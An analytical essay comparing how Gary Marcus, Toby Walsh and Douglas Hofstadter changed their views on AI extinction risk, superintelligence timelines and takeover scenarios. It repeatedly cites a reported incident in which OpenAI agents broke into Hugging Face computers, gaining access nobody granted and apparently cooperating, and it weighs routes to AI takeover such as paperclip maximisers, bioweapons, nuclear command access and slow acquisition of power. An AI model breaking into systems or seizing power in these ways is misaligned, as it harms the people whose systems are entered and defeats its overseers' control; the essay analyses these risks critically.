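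A better justification is that Marcus saw in the week's events a possibility he had missed. He had played down extinction in 2023 because the scenarios weren't concrete, and now he had a concrete one. He wrote that the danger had "crystallized" for him. Someone who discovers a new way for a bridge to collapse should trust it less, even if the bridge hasn't changed. By the same logic, he should probably have allowed for scenarios he had still not thought of.

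A detailed story feels more convincing than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. A route that needs eleven things to be true at once is clearly at risk of seeming more likely than it is. But the conditions aren't independent. If one living person already satisfies most of them, anyone estimating the risk can largely take those as given and concentrate on the rest.

A bigger problem is that the essay's scenario stops short of extinction. It ends with the reckless owner accidentally launching an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", Altman's phrase from the Senate. That is a catastrophe, which Marcus already considered likely in May. He doesn't explain how the harm would go on to kill everyone, although his 3 per cent is supposed to be the chance of extinction. The Grok episode is decent evidence that a catastrophe had become somewhat more likely, but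 much weaker evidence that extinction had.

### How resilient are people?

Marcus still gives three reasons to bet on what he calls "Team Human". People differ genetically, so one disease is unlikely to kill them all. They live nearly everywhere, so a local disaster can't reach them all. They are also resourceful, so the survivors would find ways to cope. These are good reasons to think that extinction would be very hard to cause. Even a disaster that killed 99.9 per cent of humanity would leave about eight million people alive.

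CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) summarises a report by the American research institute RAND Corporation that bears on two of the routes. The researchers concluded that AI couldn't currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. That could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch, or if AI gained unauthorised access. The report supports Marcus because it suggests that a nuclear disaster is less likely today and that access, the variable he cares about, could change that.

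The biological scenario is a stronger challenge to his argument. In it, people create new pathogens in a laboratory, deliver them to several places and infect large populations. Choosing several targets would weaken the protection that distance gives, and releasing several diseases would weaken the protection from genetic variety. It would still be difficult to reach every island and research station.

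Resourcefulness depends most on the opponent. Against an earthquake or a virus, people can learn what works and keep doing it. An intelligent enemy would learn too, and could go looking for survivors. The AI in the July 2025 scenario is not very smart, so Marcus's reasons hold up well there, and it is harder to see how that scenario ends in extinction. They apply much less well to superintelligence, which he expects to arrive eventually. Even if Marcus is right about resilience, the outcome could still be disastrous, with a few million survivors who never rebuild anything like civilisation.

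### Neither panic nor dismissal

In the autumn of 2025 Marcus reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for The Times Literary Supplement. Tegmark had called the book the most important of the decade, while The New York Times had compared it to Scientology. Introducing his review in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus placed himself somewhere in between: "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." That December, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he told an audience that nobody could really align language models. He expected any revolution to come from AGI, a different technology. He had already used the phrase "dress rehearsal" in March 2023, when he wrote that future systems might be even harder to control.

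Marcus still had a low opinion of current AI in 2026. In May, METR updated its best-known graph, which tracks the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours, which alarmed many people on social media. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the graph counts a system as succeeding at a given length if it completes half the tasks, and that the task lengths are much shorter at an 80 per cent standard. He added that the graph covers only software, where a program can often check its own work. He thought much of the recent progress probably came from symbolic tools (conventional software, such as code checkers, that the model can use), an approach he has long recommended. He also warned against assuming that any trend will continue, since a baby that doubles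 its weight in four months won't weigh a trillion pounds by college.

Marcus had criticised an earlier version of METR's graph in *The latest AI scaling graph* in 2025, so his doubts were not a response to one model. Many of them are reasonable, and METR itself says that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. But a 50 per cent success rate is a low standard only for somebody who needs every attempt to work, and a hacker needs just one success. If each attack has a 50 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 97 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Marcus's point about reliability is therefore a good reason not to let AI run a hospital, but it offers little reassurance about criminals using AI. He did hedge, writing that there was no need "(yet?)" to panic.

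The break-in at Hugging Face two months later partly fits his older argument, because OpenAI had too little control over its agents and they broke into other people's computers. But it also complicates his distinction between intelligence and power. In 2023 he wrote as if people decide how much access a program gets, by connecting it to their software or giving it the codes. The agents in July were good enough at hacking to gain access that nobody had meant to give them. When a program can break in on its own, its intelligence becomes a source of power, so Marcus can't judge the danger accurately without judging the capability accurately.

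When he left Anthropic in September, Jacob Coxon wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, putting the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that Hinton told the BBC this was "not unreasonable". Marcus (2026) responded on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, which takes its title from a television interview with Coxon.

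Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought he was a good witness to what people inside the companies believe. But Marcus argued that knowing how to build AI doesn't make somebody an expert on war, politics or how societies respond to danger. He didn't expect superintelligent machines that wanted to take over any time soon. Even if they existed and nobody could unplug them, he thought somebody would still have to explain how they would annihilate the whole species, and he had never seen a sophisticated answer. Coxon partly conceded the point when he wrote, as CityNews reported, that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

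Yudkowsky and Soares reply that somebody playing Stockfish can't predict which moves will beat them but can be confident of losing. Marcus's remarks about war suggest an answer. Chess players start with equal forces, but in a war with machines people would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies, and even a brilliant player can lose if they start with too few pieces. Marcus has complained for years that people are handing over these advantages, and in July 2025 he feared that drones and even nuclear weapons might eventually come under the command of language models. His argument about resilience depends on people keeping their advantages, so it gets weaker the more governments ignore his warning.

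He also demanded more of Coxon than he had of himself. His own scenario involving Musk and Grok ended in significant harm and didn't explain how that would lead to extinction, yet he still put the chance at 3 per cent. The two essays don't strictly contradict each other, because that estimate had no deadline and is compatible with confidence about 2030. But his tone had changed considerably. In 2025 he had quoted Yudkowsky approvingly on the industry's carelessness. Now he argued that a decade of talk about doom had mainly made OpenAI and Anthropic richer, because investors give more money whenever somebody warns that AI could kill everyone. The publicity he blamed for this included the pause letter, which he had signed.

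He may be right that such warnings help advertise the technology, although investors could also see that sales were growing rapidly. But a warning's effect on share prices doesn't show whether the warning is true.

On 5 October, Marcus was back on television to warn about AI. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and considers neither company self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework sufficient.

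### Marcus on the five points

Marcus was already taking the possibility of extinction seriously in 2013, and it is still the worst outcome he considers. In July 2025 he raised his estimate of its likelihood from vanishingly small to about 3 per cent, and he is the first author in this comparison to publish such a figure. He has always considered a lesser catastrophe much more probable. His views on timing have changed least. In 2022 he thought AGI was light-years away, and in September 2026 he still expected superintelligence only eventually.

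In 2019 Marcus worried about harm from people who trusted machines too much. In 2023 he added criminals and terrorists, and since 2025 he has also included a powerful owner who doesn't much care what happens. His proposed remedy has changed the most, from better research to binding law. That change doesn't depend on the 3 per cent estimate, because he had already asked for a regulator when he thought extinction fears were overblown, and his reasons for wanting one would be just as good if the Grok episode had never happened.

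## Toby Walsh: from doubts about the singularity to God AI

Marcus's calm about superintelligence depends partly on his belief that it is a long way off. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, already expected in 2016 that machines would outdo people within 30 or 40 years, so he needed other reasons not to expect a disaster. He has offered several since then, and they aren't all consistent with each other.

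### Six arguments against an intelligence explosion

His first reason was that machines would improve gradually. Many of the warnings at the time assumed the opposite. Stephen Hawking had told the BBC in December 2014 that a full AI would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, leaving slowly evolving humans behind. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gave six arguments against a runaway of this kind:

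1. Speed isn't intelligence. A dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess, so faster chips alone won't produce a superintelligence.
2. Human intelligence is nothing special. It is one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and there's no reason why passing that part should set off rapid growth.
3. Being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Programs that learned to recognise speech did not also learn to design better learning programs.
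4. Returns diminish. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, a machine can go on improving for ever and never get beyond doubling its intelligence.
5. Intelligence may have limits. Some could come from physics, and others from complexity, like the limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships that people seem able to keep up.
6. Some problems are too hard for any ordinary computer. Certain algorithms need more computing power than even exponential growth can supply, and no amount of power will solve a problem that mathematicians have proved undecidable.

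The last two arguments are true or plausible but not very comforting. People can't solve undecidable problems either, so a machine could outwit them without solving any. Walsh also admitted that there was no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, though he saw little reason to think the limit is far above it.

Walsh considered the third argument one of the strongest. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, agreed that it was probably the strongest of the six, but he answered it in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He argued that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, so if there is a way to make a more intelligent successor, it will find it. He conceded that nobody knows whether there is a way.

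Walsh's own evidence supports Yampolskiy. He wrote that the learning algorithms had not improved themselves, and that researchers had made them better only by applying their own intelligence. But if the work took intelligence, a machine as intelligent as those researchers could do it too, and Walsh expected such machines by the 2050s. His third argument then leaves only the question of pace, whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder, which the fourth argument already covers.

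On the fourth argument, Yampolskiy replied that shrinking improvements can still add up to something unlimited, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does. This is correct, but it's a strange example for somebody who leans towards an explosion, because the sum needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. Neither man had evidence about how fast the improvements would shrink. Walsh pointed to human IQ scores, which have risen only slowly over the past century. People are a poor guide, though, because they can't edit their own brains or make a thousand copies of their best researcher. Yampolskiy lists copying and editing among software's advantages.

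All six arguments are about whether growth will run away. If they are right, superhuman machines would still arrive, but gradually. That would give people time to notice problems and fix them, which is very useful, but it doesn't determine what the machines would do. Walsh concluded that AI's impact might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists predicted, and he wanted people to start planning for its effects on work and war.

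### From *2062* to *Faking It*

Walsh named his book *2062* (2018) after the year around which he expected machines to match and then exceed human intelligence. His worries in it were mostly about more immediate problems. The Mal Warwick on Books review focuses on his view that nobody could predict AI's net effect on employment, and on his hope that the AI revolution would lead people to rediscover what makes them human.

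Toby Walsh published *Machines Behaving Badly* in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and he was still skeptical of what machines could do. Klikauer (2023), in *Thomas Klikauer's Review of Machines Behaving Badly*, quotes him as writing that nobody could yet build a machine to match the intelligence of a two-year-old. According to AI and Faith, Walsh also wrote that we can't build moral machines today and that there were many reasons "why I suspect we will never be able to do so".

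*Faking It* (2023), Walsh's first book after ChatGPT's release, is about deception. Much of it consists of examples of ChatGPT getting things right or wrong. The publisher wanted a computer voice to read the chatbot's lines in the audiobook but couldn't find a good one, so it hired a Shakespearean actor to imitate a computer.

Walsh explained the danger in a 2024 interview with the podcast Skeptiko. "Humans can be hacked", he said. He argued that advertising is a trillion-dollar industry because it's possible to manipulate what people want. That hardly matters when they are choosing washing powder, but campaigns can use the same techniques to influence votes, and social media and AI now make them more personal and persuasive. He said democracy was at stake. He also worried about bias, and expected people to choose chatbots for their politics, as they do newspapers.

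In 2023 and 2024, the main danger Walsh saw was manipulation, which he thought threatened democracy rather than human survival. He didn't need to take a position on extinction in a book about fakery, so we can't infer much from it about how likely he thought extinction was. But his claim that people are easy to manipulate became important to his later arguments about extinction.

### Three reasons not to fear superintelligence

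Walsh wrote about AI's future again in *The Shortest History of AI* (2025). The critic André Dao, in Australian Book Review's *A worse world* (2025), describes the book as beginning and ending with a sermon against panic. Walsh expected a difficult couple of decades and thought today's children would inherit a worse world than their parents did, partly because of AI. But he was sure that researchers would eventually match human intelligence "in all its richness" and that this would be good for humanity in the end.

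Walsh promoted the British edition with an essay in Big Issue, *Will AI be the end of humanity?*. The essay is undated but was probably published in the winter of 2025–26. Walsh writes in it that Yann LeCun led AI at Meta "until recently", and LeCun announced his departure in November 2025. The magazine's appeal to readers beside the essay also mentions winter.

Walsh wrote that, given recent progress, he might now change the title of *2062* to *2042*. That date is 20 years earlier than the book's, but only four years earlier than the start of the range in his 2016 paper, which put superhuman AI 30 or 40 years away, between 2046 and 2056. He was still much more cautious than the heads of the AI companies, whose forecasts, as he listed them, all fell before 2030.

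He then gave three reasons why he doesn't fear superintelligent AI.

The first was that intelligence will bring wisdom and humility, because the smartest person knows how little they know. This is hard to reconcile with his suspicion in 2022 that nobody would ever build a moral machine. He could answer that wisdom and morality are different things, but then it's unclear why wisdom would protect anyone. Knowing the limits of one's knowledge can help someone do harm, as when a burglar checks whether anybody is home. Walsh also undermined the point a few paragraphs later, when he joked that intelligent people attach too much importance to intelligence and that a visit to any university will show its limits, which, if true, means that intelligence hasn't made his colleagues humble.

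Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* offers a better version of this argument. It proposes that engineers build machines that are unsure what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to ask, and to let people switch it off, because their wanting to do so would be evidence that it was making a mistake. Such uncertainty would make the machine much safer. But Russell presented it as something engineers have to design, and he didn't expect it to arise automatically from intelligence.

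Walsh's second reason was that the world already contains superintelligences, namely companies and governments. No single person knows how to build an iPhone or a nuclear power station, but the people at Apple and Westinghouse collectively do, and these companies haven't ended human affairs. I find this the most interesting of the three reasons because it shows that something can be far more capable than any individual without being a catastrophe. It also suggests looking at what keeps companies under control.

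Companies are made of people, which answers much of Walsh's argument. Employees need food and clean air like everybody else, they go home at night, and some of them refuse orders or talk to journalists. An AI system need not have any of these limitations. It could, for instance, work without breaks, another advantage on Yampolskiy's list. The existing superintelligences also have a worse record than Walsh implies. He wrote in September 2026 that the world had come close to nuclear war by mistake several times in the past fifty years, and governments, which he counts as superintelligences, built the weapons.

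His third reason was competition. Eight billion human minds compete with each other, as Apple does with Samsung, and this stops any one of them from dominating. Whether AI systems can restrain each other in the same way depends on how fast they improve. Suppose two developers are six months apart. If their systems double in ability every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, and the rival can still restrain it. If they double every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable and there is no real competition. Anyone who relies on competition therefore has to be fairly confident that AI won't improve at a runaway pace, which is the old question about the singularity.

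Competition, even between equals, protects only the competitors and whoever they depend on. Apple and Samsung both need customers, but competing machines might not need people. The machines might also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

### *God AI*

Walsh's *God AI* (2026) came out in Australia on 1 September. Its Australian subtitle is *Boom or Doom? What to Expect When Machines Outsmart Us*, and the fifth and sixth of its eight chapters are called "X-Risk" and "AI Extinction". None of his earlier books gave the subject this much prominence.

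The publisher's description of *God AI* on an Australian bookseller's site opens with the question of whether it is "game over for humanity" and refers to "clear risks that powerful AI threatens our very existence as a species". The description of the American edition (Walsh, 2026) is more balanced, and according to it Walsh thinks that a great boon and the extinction of humanity are both "very real possibilities".

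Reviewers found a more hesitant book than the Australian description suggests. It says the game might be over, but also discusses at length why it might not be. Books+Publishing, a trade magazine, says Walsh concludes that AI will reflect humanity's values and flaws, which it found as reassuring as it was disturbing. Nick Mattiske, in Insights Magazine's *Centaurs or Idols?*, calls Walsh equivocal and says he repeats the claims of AI's boosters, then wonders whether they are overstated. By Mattiske's account, Walsh concedes that AI could become our oppressor but thinks it more likely that our oppressors will use AI to spread misinformation, cut wages and wage war.

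Bill Browne, who directs a programme on democracy and accountability, was more impressed by the danger. His review in The Point says that Walsh explains why people are rightly concerned about extinction, sets out the arguments that it will never happen, and refuses to be complacent. Walsh expects AI to surpass human intelligence, Browne writes, probably within this lifetime. But Browne thinks the longest chapter, on existential risk, is the weakest. In it Walsh looks for things that could kill literally everyone:

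- cobalt bombs, nuclear weapons designed to leave long-lasting radioactive fallout;
- "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise;
- a genetic bottleneck that takes hundreds of years to develop.

Browne complains that this leaves out war, famine and disease, which could kill billions without ending the species. This is a little unfair to a chapter about extinction, because what could kill everybody is a real question, and Marcus was right to press Coxon on it. Browne's criticism of the chapter's usefulness is stronger. Walsh himself concludes that the lessons of past extinctions are "disappointingly modest", which is a poor result for the longest chapter. He also sounds less confident than he did the year before. In the same review of *The Shortest History of AI*, Dao traced Walsh's optimism to his faith in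 learning the lessons of the past. Those lessons came from history more broadly, so the two remarks don't contradict each other, but in 2026 Walsh found less to learn from the past.

Walsh connects fear of AI extinction with a cluster of movements popular among technologists, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and describes their followers as white male geeks. This may explain why the idea spread where it did, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is true. Browne makes another good criticism, that it isn't clear why these people's fears are mistaken if Walsh's own are credible.

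In *God AI*, Walsh also seems to retreat from the 2016 paper. Mattiske reports that he now sees a real potential for exponential growth, because language models can train themselves to get better and computers can work at it all day. In 2016 Walsh called runaway exponential growth improbable and pointed out that the learning algorithms were not improving themselves. He hasn't dropped all six arguments. He still thinks doomsday scenarios overestimate how much AI can improve, notes that it might run into limits on resources and computing speed, and has a chapter called "Limits". But the argument he once considered among his strongest fits worst with Mattiske's account. Without that argument, the case from competition also loses some support.

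### The King Midas problem

Live Science published an excerpt from the book, *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), about what happens when somebody gives an advanced AI a badly thought-out instruction. In the Greek myth, Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold, gets his wish, and then finds that he can't eat. In the AI version, as in the paperclip story, a person states a goal but leaves out something that seemed too obvious to mention, and a powerful machine carries out the goal as stated.

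Some of this worry is out of date, because today's chatbots are fairly good at guessing what people mean. But developers still face a version of it, even when a system guesses well. They train a system by rewarding it for something they can measure, such as its score on a test, and hope this produces what they want. The system may learn to pursue the score instead. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this pattern, since nobody at OpenAI had wanted a high score if it meant a break-in.

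In the myth, the god Dionysus takes pity on Midas and lets him wash the gift away in a river. Walsh isn't sure that people could similarly withdraw an instruction to an AI once they saw the results. According to Mattiske, he argues that AI is becoming so embedded in other systems that turning off the power is no longer an option.

The problem is also hard to reconcile with the first of Walsh's three reasons. If intelligence reliably brought wisdom, an intelligent machine would know that Midas didn't want to starve, and nobody would need to worry about careless wishes. Walsh didn't mention wisdom when he discussed the paperclip machine in September. He said instead that the machine would lack the necessary power.

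### Five ways AI might kill everyone

He made that argument in an essay for The Conversation later in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the headlines. CNA reprinted the essay as *How would AI kill all humans?* Walsh ranks five scenarios from least to most probable and offers some good news about all but one.

| Scenario, least probable first | How it would happen | The good news |
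|---|---|---|
| Something nobody can foresee | A superintelligence thinks of a method that people can't imagine | Superintelligence is "perhaps some distance away" |
| Paperclips | A machine uses up the planet, and the people on it, for a badly specified goal | It would need permission and would meet resistance |
| Bioweapons | A superintelligence makes and releases a new virus | Viruses that spread easily are usually less deadly |
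| Nuclear war | AI gets into the chain of command, or gives the military false intelligence | Stockpiles are down, though perhaps still enough to kill half of humanity |
| Social breakdown | AI destroys jobs, trust, politics and relationships until society can't support human life | None |

The order is odd. Walsh says the list also runs roughly from the vaguest scenario to the most precise, as if precision made a scenario more probable, when it usually makes it less so. "Something nobody can foresee" covers every method that isn't on the list, and there is no obvious reason to rank it last. His good news about it concerns only timing, and he immediately weakens it by adding that AI had recently solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics. He has also just moved his own forecast forward by twenty years, so he can't take much reassurance from the scenario being far off.

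Walsh writes that researchers at Stanford used an AI model to design sixteen new viruses, which a mail-order laboratory then made, and that all of this cost a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. He counters that a virus which kills its victims quickly has less time to spread. This is only a tendency in nature, since smallpox spread very well while killing about three in ten of those who caught it. Somebody designing a virus could also aim for a long delay before the first symptoms. Walsh's other evidence is better. COVID-19 killed less than 1 per cent of humanity, and even the Black Death, which he dates a century too early, left most Europeans alive at a time when nobody knew what caused it.

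Walsh doesn't count a disaster that leaves half of humanity alive as extinction. He applies this demanding standard to bioweapons and nuclear war, but not to his preferred extinction scenario, the collapse of society. Societies have collapsed many times, and there have always been survivors. A world without jobs, trustworthy news or functioning politics would be miserable and might be very violent. Walsh says people would "slowly but surely" lose the ability to support human life at any scale, but he doesn't explain how. Marcus didn't explain this in July 2025 either.

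The list makes much more sense as a ranking of catastrophes. Social breakdown doesn't require superintelligence, and it starts from harms that already exist. I suspect Walsh really believes this, and presented it as a view about extinction because of the headlines about Coxon. That would also explain why he has no good news about the fifth scenario. He writes that society "might easily break", then ends by hoping that readers won't be too worried.

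### Intelligence is not power

Walsh says, in the book as well as elsewhere, that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power. Marcus had drawn that distinction in 2023 to warn about mediocre AI, but Walsh uses it to reassure people about superintelligence. He argues that a machine would need planning permission to turn the planet into paperclip factories. Even if it got permission, there would be a public outcry, lawsuits, and activists in front of the bulldozers. In his view, the world is full of such obstacles, which stop even very intelligent people from getting their way.

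The joke has a serious point. Stories about superintelligence often skip from making a plan to carrying it out, and most of the difficulty in human affairs lies in getting from one to the other. If a machine had to buy land, hire builders and wait for deliveries, the delays would give people many chances to notice what it was doing.

But planning permission is a barrier only to those who ask for it, and OpenAI's agents didn't ask Hugging Face for access. Walsh's essay gives another example in its section on nuclear war. In 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet destroyed some of Iran's centrifuges even though they were supposedly cut off from the internet. Someone probably carried it in on a USB stick. In both cases cleverness was enough to get around a barrier that people had relied on.

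Friction also comes largely from people, and Walsh had warned in 2024 that people can be hacked. If AI can manipulate voters, it can presumably manipulate planning officers, judges and protesters too. A persuasive AI might achieve many of its goals legally and with public support. Walsh can't easily maintain both that AI is persuasive enough to threaten democracy and that a far more intelligent AI couldn't overcome a local campaign group.

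Walsh offers data centres as a real-life version of the paperclip factories and is encouraged by the growing public resistance to them. They are a mixed example, because the resistance had not yet stopped much: by his own figure in the Big Issue, investment in AI was running at over $1 billion a day. Companies built the data centres because they wanted them and had the money, so the machines didn't have to have any power. AI systems may be most likely to gain power this way, with people handing it over for ordinary commercial reasons. Here Walsh's concern about switching things off is more convincing than his joke about permits.

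I think a sudden takeover is less likely because intelligence is not the same as power. That difference offers much less protection against a slow takeover, and it gives governments a reason to preserve the obstacles to AI turning intelligence into power, for instance by keeping AI out of nuclear command and making sure essential services can run without it.

### Timing, attention or likelihood?

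Walsh has brought his forecast forward from 2062, the date in his title, to 2042 because of recent progress in AI, which is a sensible reason to revise it. The size of the change depends on which of his earlier forecasts one starts from.

Walsh's focus has shifted further, from jobs in 2018 to fakes and manipulation in 2023 and, by 2026, a book centred on extinction. Some of that shift must reflect demand, since readers and editors were also asking about extinction, and he wrote the September essay in response to the news.

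There's little sign that Walsh's estimate of likelihood has changed, though he hasn't given a number. He told readers in the winter of 2025–26 that he didn't fear superintelligence, and in September 2026 not to be too worried. The second statement is slightly less reassuring than the first, and his publisher's phrase "very real possibilities" is less reassuring still, but a real possibility can be unlikely. He hasn't said how the earlier date affects the risk. Like the invented Anna Berg, he should think an AI catastrophe by 2050 is more likely than he used to, unless he has also come to think that superhuman machines would be safer.

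The worst outcome Walsh considers is extinction. In 2016 he presented it mostly as other people's prediction, but he now discusses it at length as something he himself considers possible. The route he takes most seriously still involves people misusing AI and the slow damage it does to work, politics and trust. Misalignment, in the form of the King Midas problem, is more prominent than before, but he ranks its best-known version next to last.

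Walsh has been consistent about remedies. He called for planning in 2016 and has campaigned for years for limits on AI, above all on weapons that choose their own targets. He has argued against these weapons at the United Nations in New York and Geneva. Such limits would help with several of his five scenarios, and the case for them doesn't depend on whether the machines arrive in 2042 or 2062.

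## Douglas Hofstadter: a sceptic of machine intelligence who became afraid

Douglas Hofstadter brought his forecast for superhuman AI forward by centuries, and said in 2023 that he thought about the prospect practically all the time and hated it. Toby Walsh, who brought his own forecast forward by twenty years, did not become much more afraid.

Hofstadter is a professor of cognitive science and comparative literature at Indiana University. His Pulitzer Prize-winning book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) is about how a self can arise from parts that have none. *The Book That Changed How We Think About Thinking* (Coy, 2026) explains his answer, the "strange loop", in which someone climbs through the levels of a hierarchy and ends up back at the start. He modelled it on a proof by the logician Kurt Gödel, who gave every formula a number so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement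 about formulas. Gödel then constructed a formula that in effect means "this formula cannot be proved". Hofstadter thought a brain does something similar when it builds a model of itself.

Many young readers concluded that the secret of intelligence, including artificial intelligence, would have a lot to do with such loops. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls being one of them. Hofstadter never thought machine minds were impossible, but he thought they were too far off to worry about.

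### Chess, Chopin and the meeting at Google

Near the end of the book, Hofstadter listed ten questions about AI and guessed at the answers. One guess was that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had persuaded him that experts recognise kinds of position at a glance and that a program couldn't make up for lacking this ability by searching through moves. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching through moves.

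Hofstadter decided that chess was more mechanical than people had realised, and he kept his high opinion of intelligence. That is a reasonable response to one surprise, but anyone who responds this way every time can never discover that machines are becoming intelligent, because each task that machines master no longer counts as a sign of intelligence.

He found music harder to dismiss. He had guessed that programs wouldn't write anything beautiful until they had emotions as complex as ours, and he would have staked his life on it. Then he heard mazurkas by EMI, a program that imitates composers. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI, and many of the faculty mistook EMI's for Chopin's.

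In May 2014, Hofstadter told about twenty Google engineers, some of whom had gone into AI because of his book, that he was terrified. Melanie Mitchell, who was there, describes the meeting in her 2019 guide, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes her account at length. After interviewing him, she concluded that he feared creativity, emotion and perhaps consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce, a mere "bag of tricks", and that he wasn't worried about machines being too clever or malicious. He told her that if a small chip could trivialise a mind like Chopin's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about.

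Mitchell's summary is a little too simple, because Hofstadter also told her that computers might suddenly become smarter than people and turn them into "relics". He strongly doubted that the singularity was coming, but he had taken it seriously enough to organise symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000. So by 2014 he was afraid that machines would make the human mind seem less special and, less confidently, that they would surpass it, but neither was a fear of human extinction.

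### Google Translate and fried eggs

In public, Hofstadter kept criticising how little the machines understood. His January 2018 essay in The Atlantic, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), begins with his surprise that a friend who knew Danish well was using Google Translate to write to a Dane who spoke fluent English. Hofstadter tried the program on a sentence about a couple who own his and her cars, his and her towels and so on. In French, the possessive agrees with the thing owned, whoever owns it, so Google produced the equivalent of "its car and its car" and lost the distinction between his and hers. He says in a passage quoted in Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation* that when he translates, he reads the original until its ideas set off related ideas, and only then looks for a natural way to express them in the other language.

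He was just as unimpressed by GPT-3, an earlier model from OpenAI. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in The Economist in June 2022, he described questions that he and a colleague had put to it. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 replied that they typically eat toast and fruit. It also told them that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. He called the answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalls email exchanges that month in which Hofstadter, like Gary Marcus, was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

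Terrence Sejnowski had a good answer to this, which appears in slides on the National Academies website. If the user first told GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it did so for the question about the bridge and still correctly answered where the 1992 Olympics took place. A few examples don't prove much, but they suggest that GPT-3 could sometimes recognise an absurd question and by default answered as if it made sense. Hofstadter had tested GPT-3 without that instruction, so his results are weaker evidence of what it could do.

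Hofstadter ended the Economist essay by predicting that machine consciousness was at least decades away. He asked readers not to hold him to this, because the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

### The belief that collapsed

A year later he had changed his mind. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview posted on 29 June 2023, Kim asked him what terrified him about AI. He recalled the computers of about 1960, which were so rigid that one typing error could ruin a program. He had expected such machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, and had never imagined that they would surpass it. Deep Blue, the Go programs, better translation and finally ChatGPT had destroyed that belief. He now thought human beings would soon be "eclipsed". Part of him thought "soon" meant five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

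Hofstadter had also been wrong about what kind of machine could think. In an essay about EMI, he had written that he didn't expect full human intelligence to come from an architecture much simpler than the brain's. Large language models are feed-forward, meaning signals pass through the network in one direction only, and he told Kim he would never have thought anything deep could come out of that. He now wondered whether the mind was less complex than he had believed when he wrote his books, a discovery he had dreaded in 2014.

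Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that although signals flow one way while a model produces a word, that word then becomes part of the input for the next, much as a person might think by writing notes and rereading them. Aaronson doesn't count this as self-reference. He adds that nobody had to build self-reference into the systems of 2026, yet they can discuss themselves better than most people could. If he's right, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* was a poor guide to building AI, though it may still be right about people.

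Hofstadter gave a better reason for his change of mind to the New York Times columnist David Brooks. He had long argued that intelligence means finding the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy, as when somebody recognises a case of sour grapes. In *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*, Brooks (2023) reports Hofstadter saying that AI couldn't do this reliably two years earlier and now did it all the time. Hofstadter had chosen this test long before any machine could pass it, so the result should count for more with him than an impressive demonstration of something else. Brooks objected that chatbots only piggyback on human thought. Their abilities may come from human thought, but that doesn't obviously limit how far those abilities can go.

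His change of mind about consciousness is less well supported, because it reflects a lower standard as well as better machines. In 2022, he wrote that a machine could have flexible concepts without being conscious, because consciousness would also require it to know itself very well. In 2023, he told Kim that a system's words have meaning if they consistently match the world, and that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness.

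### What the press made of it

Brooks attributed the change to the five years since Hofstadter's Google Translate essay. That is misleading, because Hofstadter was already terrified in 2014, four years before he wrote it. He could consistently think Google Translate was shallow and fear its successors. By 2023, he had come to expect that what he feared would happen soon.

Reports also differed on what he feared. He had told Kim that it wasn't clear whether AI would mean the end of humanity, but that this was "certainly conceivable". If it didn't, he said, people would be a very small phenomenon compared with something as incomprehensible to them as they are to cockroaches. Brooks quoted the part about cockroaches but left out the possibility of extinction. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted both parts and likened Hofstadter's beliefs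 to those of people who focus on existential risk. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) put him on the side of the "AI doomers", a strong label for someone who called the end of humanity conceivable.

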